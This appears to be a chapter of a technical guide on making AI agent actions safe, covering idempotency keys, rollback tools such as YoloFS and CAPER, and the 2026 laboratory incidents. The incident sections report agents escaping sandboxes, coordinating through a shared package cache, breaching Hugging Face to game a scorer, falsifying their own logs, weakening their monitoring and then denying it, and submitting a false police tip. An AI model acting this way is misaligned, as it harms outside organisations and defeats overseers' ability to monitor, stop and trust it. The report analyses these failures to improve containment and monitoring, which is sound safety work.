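A crash can also happen after a step takes effect but before the runtime records it. *Activity Definition*, a page in the documentation for Temporal, a widely used durable execution system, warns that the runtime will then repeat the step, which may charge a customer twice if the step is a payment.

AWS's *Idempotency and retries* describes two ways to handle an interrupted step. By default, AWS's system runs the step again, which could repeat a payment. Developers can instead have it stop with an error, but then someone has to check whether the payment went through.

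An idempotency key avoids this choice. Suppose an agent pays invoice 88 and sends the key `pay-88` with the request. The payment service stores the key, so if the reply gets lost and the agent tries again with `pay-88`, the service recognises the key and doesn't charge again. The program has to save the key before the first attempt, because generating a new key on each run would make the retry look like a new payment. The service also has to support keys, and many don't.

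Without a key, a careful agent might check whether the first request worked before repeating it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well this works in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services, including billing and email. The strongest models duplicated a write in 0.5% of runs when it had taken effect and only the reply was lost, but in 56% when the original request was still in progress. In those cases, they checked, found nothing and tried again, and then the first request also went through.

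Even a better model can't reliably tell a delayed request from a lost one, because the two look identical until the delayed one arrives. Waiting works if the maximum delay is short and known. In a test with delays of up to two hours, requests were executed exactly once in 84% of runs when the wait before checking was an hour. Software that attached keys automatically raised this to 94% and cut the average run from 50 simulated minutes to 1.5.

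Across the main faults Li tested, offering keys on every write lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key, which is a good reason for the harness to attach keys itself. The agents' reports were also unreliable. In 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something, they said the task was completed.

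Preventing duplicate actions doesn't establish whether an action happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) interrupted an agent runtime at chosen points and compared its records with those of the system it was changing. The full design repeated none of 200 actions, while simpler designs repeated 117. A design with idempotency keys but no reconciliation (checking the other system to find out what happened) produced no duplicates, but it couldn't determine the outcome of any of 100 actions that had taken effect just before a crash. The full design handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, so it suits payments better than routine file edits.

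### Ways to undo a change

Version control is the easiest way to undo changes to code. In the running example, a developer who still has a copy of the deleted branch can push it back to the server. But Git restores only what someone has committed, and projects usually configure it to ignore files such as `.env`.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among cases where recoverability was known, 31% were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved some permanent loss. Many of the agents had changed files outside the project, which Git doesn't track, and an agent can also delete the folder where Git keeps its history. The reports are public complaints and security findings, so they probably overrepresent serious cases.

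A snapshot of a whole disk or virtual machine covers every file on it, but restoring it also discards whatever the user has done since it was taken. An app's code and data also have to match, so Replit's checkpoints restore both. Neon, which used to host Replit's test databases, says it creates a branch of the database as it stood at the chosen moment, without making a full copy, while Replit loads the matching code.

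A service can also delay the destructive step. Abdelwahab explains in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* that Railway marks the data for deletion, emails the administrators and waits 48 hours for someone to cancel. Railway uses durable execution so that the wait survives a server crash. The PocketOS agent bypassed the dashboard's safeguards by calling the API directly, so a service has to apply the delay to every way of deleting data.

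### Staging file changes with YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that lets an agent work as if its changes were real but leaves the original files untouched until the user accepts them. YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes and keeps or discards them. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before a command opens a sensitive file that no rule covers yet.

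The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the damage went ahead in ten tasks, and in the other one Claude asked the user first. With YoloFS, Claude noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it considered the changes normal, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS left Claude Code's success rate about the same and cut its interruptions of the user by more than half.

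### CAPER: judging a command by its effects

The automated reviewers described earlier judge a command mainly by its text. But `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a program, runs whatever the project's `Makefile` specifies, so in some projects it might delete the source code too. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPER, which runs the command first and then decides whether to keep the result.

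CAPER takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command with the network disabled and holds back the output. It then condenses the record of the command's system calls into a short report on changed files, attempted connections, output and any secrets the command read. A separate model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

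The researchers compared CAPER with six existing systems on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which an agent causes harm if it carries out a legitimate request carelessly. YoloFS-Ext extends the YoloFS tests to 102 tasks with damage hidden inside a tool. Each task is paired with a harmless twin that uses the same request and command. The false-block column gives the share of twins in which a system blocked the necessary command.

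| System | How it decides | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks completed safely | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Every command runs | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% | None possible |
| CARE | Fixed rules, then a model for unclear cases | 15.0% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | Guard model | 18.8% | 94.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Guard model | 18.6% | 62.7% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
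| Qwen3Guard | Guard model | 16.0% | 67.6% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Rules and a model | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | Agent inspects its own changes | 21.2% | 35.3% | 22.5% | None possible |
| CAPER | Separate model inspects the effects | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

Running the command helps mainly because the reviewer no longer has to guess. Without the report, CAPER's reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When a model predicted the effects by reading the relevant files, harm fell to 3.9%, lower than with CAPER, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the twins. The typical decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report.

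YoloFS and CAPER both make file changes reversible, but YoloFS relies on the agent that ran the command to notice the damage. In Wu and colleagues' test, the agent rolled back its changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. These figures apparently leave out the user's final review, so they understate how well YoloFS protects someone who reads the list of changes. The agent also ran on GLM-5.3-Flash, a different model from the one in the original YoloFS tests.

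The auto mode result also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and an OpenAI model as the reviewer. Still, with the same models, replacing auto mode's reviewer with CAPER cut harm from 62.7% to 6.9% on YoloFS-Ext and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER. However, the agent safely completed only 48.6% of SABER tasks with CAPER, compared with 57.4% without approval.

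A hostile tool could behave harmlessly during the trial and do damage later, and neither benchmark tests this. CAPER also depends on a capable reviewer. A weaker model given the same reports let harm through in 33.3% of the YoloFS-Ext tasks.

### Actions that nobody can undo

CAPER can restore files inside its container, but not anything outside it. In the running example, it could try out the tests and the package's set-up script if the package was already downloaded. It couldn't try out deleting branches on the shared server, because the command would either fail for lack of a network or actually delete them. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers could safely allow access to approved sites such as package registries, since a rollback would remove whatever the command downloaded. But an approved site can also receive data, as the Cowork file leak showed.

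People can sometimes compensate for an action they can't undo, such as by refunding a payment, sending a correction or replacing a leaked password. Li still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate, because the customer had paid twice until the refund. Replacing a password doesn't recover data that someone has already used it to copy.

A fixed rule, an automated reviewer or a person therefore has to check the action before an agent sends a message, makes a payment or releases a secret. If it's unclear whether such an action went through, the runtime shouldn't just try again. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for an agent runtime, blocks automatic retries until there is enough evidence of what happened.

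When a service can delay an action, the check can come after the agent issues it, but only if someone notices the problem in time. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, among users whose awareness was known, 83% noticed the harm immediately, 10% found out later, perhaps after a 48-hour window would have closed, and 8% remained unaware, mostly because the agent had silently leaked credentials.

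## Monitoring and stopping agents: the 2026 laboratory incidents

When AI companies train and test models, thousands of agents run at once with nobody watching them, so damage is hard to notice in time. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' systems during such work, and one incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

### From a log entry to a stopped run

Monitoring starts with a record of the agent's commands, network connections and results. The record is of little use if the agent can edit it, so Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* recommends an append-only log out of the agent's reach, like the one in Airlock.

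The record is usually far too long for people to read. Ordinary code can search it for fixed patterns, such as attempts to connect to many network ports in turn. A model can also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. In the running example, a search through configuration files might look like routine debugging in the command log, while the chain of thought shows that the agent is looking for another token because GitHub refused the push.

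This works only while agents reason openly. If training penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave the revealing parts out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company tries not to train on reasoning text for that reason, but found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs.

When a monitor raises an alert, somebody has to understand it and have the authority to stop the run. An engineer on call may hesitate to end another team's expensive experiment, so a company needs to decide in advance who can stop a run. Software can also do it automatically, which is faster, but a false alarm then ends legitimate work. The harm is small if the run is a test that can be restarted, and larger if the agent is halfway through moving a customer's data.

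### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes, many of them without internet access. Agents could still install software through Artifactory, a package mirror on OpenAI's own network. The agents shared one login and could both read and write files on the service, so agents in separate sandboxes could leave files for one another.

On 12 May an agent in a training run lacked a file it needed for its task, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service became a message board. By 26 May agents were also reaching the internet by getting Artifactory to make requests for them. On 26 June some agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, and on 4 July their traffic overloaded it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board.

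Evaluations resumed on 7 July with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents. By the next day some had found a new route to the internet and set up a new board. On 10 July one of them found a public dataset containing 14 working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and posted the credentials for the others.

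According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July agents ran their own code on 41 production workers (the processes that handle datasets) at Hugging Face. They took production credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

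The attack ended without OpenAI stopping it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack lost momentum early on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped at the same moment. They think some outside process probably ended those runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Why OpenAI missed the early signs

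| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team observed an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and evaluations continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After the outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations two days later |
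| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory credentials | OpenAI began stopping evaluations, found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it on 21 July |

The alert on 19 July was about agents gaining administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research machines, not about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered its part in that attack only when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. None of OpenAI's monitors had identified the attack while it was happening.

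According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or what it meant, although a team had observed it in May and responders had described it in June.

The July responders also treated what they found mainly as a flaw in a package service. They fixed it, but the agents still had tasks they couldn't solve and a service they could all write to. OpenAI says behaviour like this doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and recognising it can require several specialist teams.

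In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) infers that OpenAI also had effectively no security team that could overrule researchers about training and evaluation runs. Green is a cryptographer with no inside knowledge of the company, but OpenAI's plan gives the inference some support because it promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The Stack, a technology news site, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to an incident of this kind.

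### What OpenAI concluded afterwards

OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with no legitimate way to succeed kept looking for other ways, and they were more likely to find the board and join in when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. OpenAI did this analysis after the incident but used attempts made before it, so an earlier check could have identified the same tasks.

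Earlier training had made the problem worse. In one run that contributed to the main model, agents probed their surroundings more and more often and sometimes earned a reward for it.

The evaluations also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability. It also hadn't applied its production system prompt or its automated action reviewer. Monitors read agents' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations.

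OpenAI's other findings are retrospective estimates of what those safeguards would have done. The largest effect comes from a test OpenAI created after the incident. It reports that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop" more than a hundredfold with the production harness and system prompt, compared with the lighter prompts it uses for research models. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and "can drop" suggests a best case more than an average. The harness and the prompt changed together, so the test can't separate their effects.

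A hundredfold reduction might not have been enough at this scale. About 700 agents took part in the attack, so about seven would have remained, and a single agent's request for help was enough to start the main July board.

OpenAI also ran Auto-review on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But it had improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the calculation is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one. An alarm also has to lead to a decision, and the run continued after the alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

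### What METR and Redwood Research found

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and focused on the week from 7 to 13 July. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Over 90% of the agents active on the board joined the attack on Hugging Face once it was under way. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a highly persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

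OpenAI's technical report describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they had.

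Agents also tampered with the record of their own actions, falsifying the result of at least one tool call in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. The cases found were small, obvious tests, though the investigators could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a different log from the transcripts, but neither report establishes whether they do. Either way, the tampering is a strong argument for Haldar's rule about keeping logs out of an agent's reach.

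The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they were trying to fool a scorer rather than people. This helps explain why monitors that read the reasoning did so well when run after the fact. A model that tried to deceive its monitors would be a harder test.

The investigators had far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They report that it often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically, and they can't rule out that it misled them. The investigation didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so it doesn't confirm the hundredfold reduction or the earlier alarm.

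### Stronger isolation and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. It also requires monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For its stronger Astra models, it requires this monitoring for all tool use.

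The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. In June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Since OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to go out, an agent could still run for about an hour before being paused. That would have been soon enough in July, when the agents needed most of a day to spread through Hugging Face's systems, but a faster attack could spread further before staff paused it. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's lesson that attacks at machine speed make ordinary weaknesses more damaging for defenders. OpenAI is building software to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and it eventually aims to make shutdown automatic in severe cases.

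On 25 July, OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August.

Less than a month later, another agent got out, using a gap in OpenAI's network settings to contact an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert this time, but a person stopped the agent only about two and a half hours after the alert was confirmed, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *Agent是关不住的* (2026). If the 30-minute rule covered that alert, staff took far longer than it allowed. On 20 September OpenAI paused training, evaluation and other use of its strongest models with tools, and resumed on 1 October.

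OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes stricter containment, including offline environments for training. OpenAI had asked its strongest models to attack the new defences. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and reach the internet, and OpenAI used the results to close gaps before resuming frontier training.

### Anthropic's incidents

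OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so the models didn't have to break out of it. Claude had been told in its instructions that there was no connection.

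The search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some with internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among the missed transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts. Simple checks for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases as serious. Such reviews can find incidents that nobody noticed, but too late to stop them.

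In separate tests, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic responded in August with a classifier that monitors evaluations in real time. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier alerts a person, and it blocks the action and ends the task without waiting for a response.

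Anthropic also asks outside testers to confirm that each task is solvable and to check the sandbox before every evaluation. It asks them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the model has no internet access may be false. A model that gets online despite such a statement might treat the systems it reaches as part of the simulation.

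Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers milder behaviour that is closer to an agent's everyday work. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

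Fortune reported in October that one of the forms was a Philadelphia police page for tips about unsolved murders. Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip there in July, which was marked as spam. The police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the submission. A monitor that looks for escapes would probably miss such a case, because submitting a form on a public website is ordinary traffic. To catch it, the monitor would need information about the agent's task.

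### Further cases at OpenAI

Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In June an agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government didn't learn of it until September.

On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. The agents had been able to change their own monitoring settings, so those settings need the same protection as the logs.

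### Would better sandboxes have been enough?

Some critics think OpenAI built its test environment badly. The Stack notes that one of the company's engineers gave a talk on 1 July about the strong isolation of its microVM sandboxes, while the package service offered a way around them. Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told the site that agents didn't need to reach that service, because someone outside the sandbox could have placed the packages in a read-only folder. He also criticised the apparent lack of monitoring. Haldar likewise blames a lack of basic systems and harness engineering.

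The package service was not the only weakness. According to OpenAI's later technical report, two agents also separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes on 9 July. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the whole problem as mostly ordinary.

Green agrees that the laboratories have not done containment properly, and concludes that nobody can yet tell whether the models or the infrastructure are to blame. But he doubts that good sandboxes would be enough. A useful agent has to take in information, and other agents can influence it if they can write to the source of that information. The OpenAI agents worked in separate sandboxes, yet notes in a shared cache still changed their behaviour.

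Deployed assistants share email, chat channels and documents in much the same way. Green expects that a planted instruction could spread from one assistant to the next like a computer worm, even if every assistant stayed in its sandbox. Filtering those channels would require trusting another model.

Green's main example is an agent that had doubts about attacking Hugging Face but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. He also says this agent called the attack "clearly unethical", but in OpenAI's account those words came from a different agent, which refused to take part.

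The view that poorly built environments caused the incidents would be much stronger if equally capable agents worked for months in well-built ones without escaping or coordinating. Those environments would have live monitoring, someone ready to stop a run, and no shared service that agents could write to. The September escape fits this view because it depended on a gap in the network settings. The July message board also fits, because agents with read-only access to packages couldn't have left notes there.

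Agents that influence one another despite these precautions would be evidence for Green, and OpenAI's October tests provide some. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that agents in separate virtual machines, with no network link or shared files, communicated through the hardware they shared. But OpenAI had asked them to look for a way to do this, and had given the attacking models source code and information about known flaws. The channel was also slow, according to 虎嗅网. The result shows that closing every channel is very difficult, but it doesn't show that agents would use such a channel without being asked.

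An instruction that spread among deployed assistants without any sandbox failing would be much stronger evidence. At the end of September, Green knew of no such attack outside a laboratory, although OpenAI had shown that models will pass on planted, self-copying instructions. Bad construction explains most of what happened in test environments in 2026. Green's argument is stronger for deployed assistants, because people want them to read what others write. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and tests in which agents receive messages from unfamiliar agents could show how much that helps.
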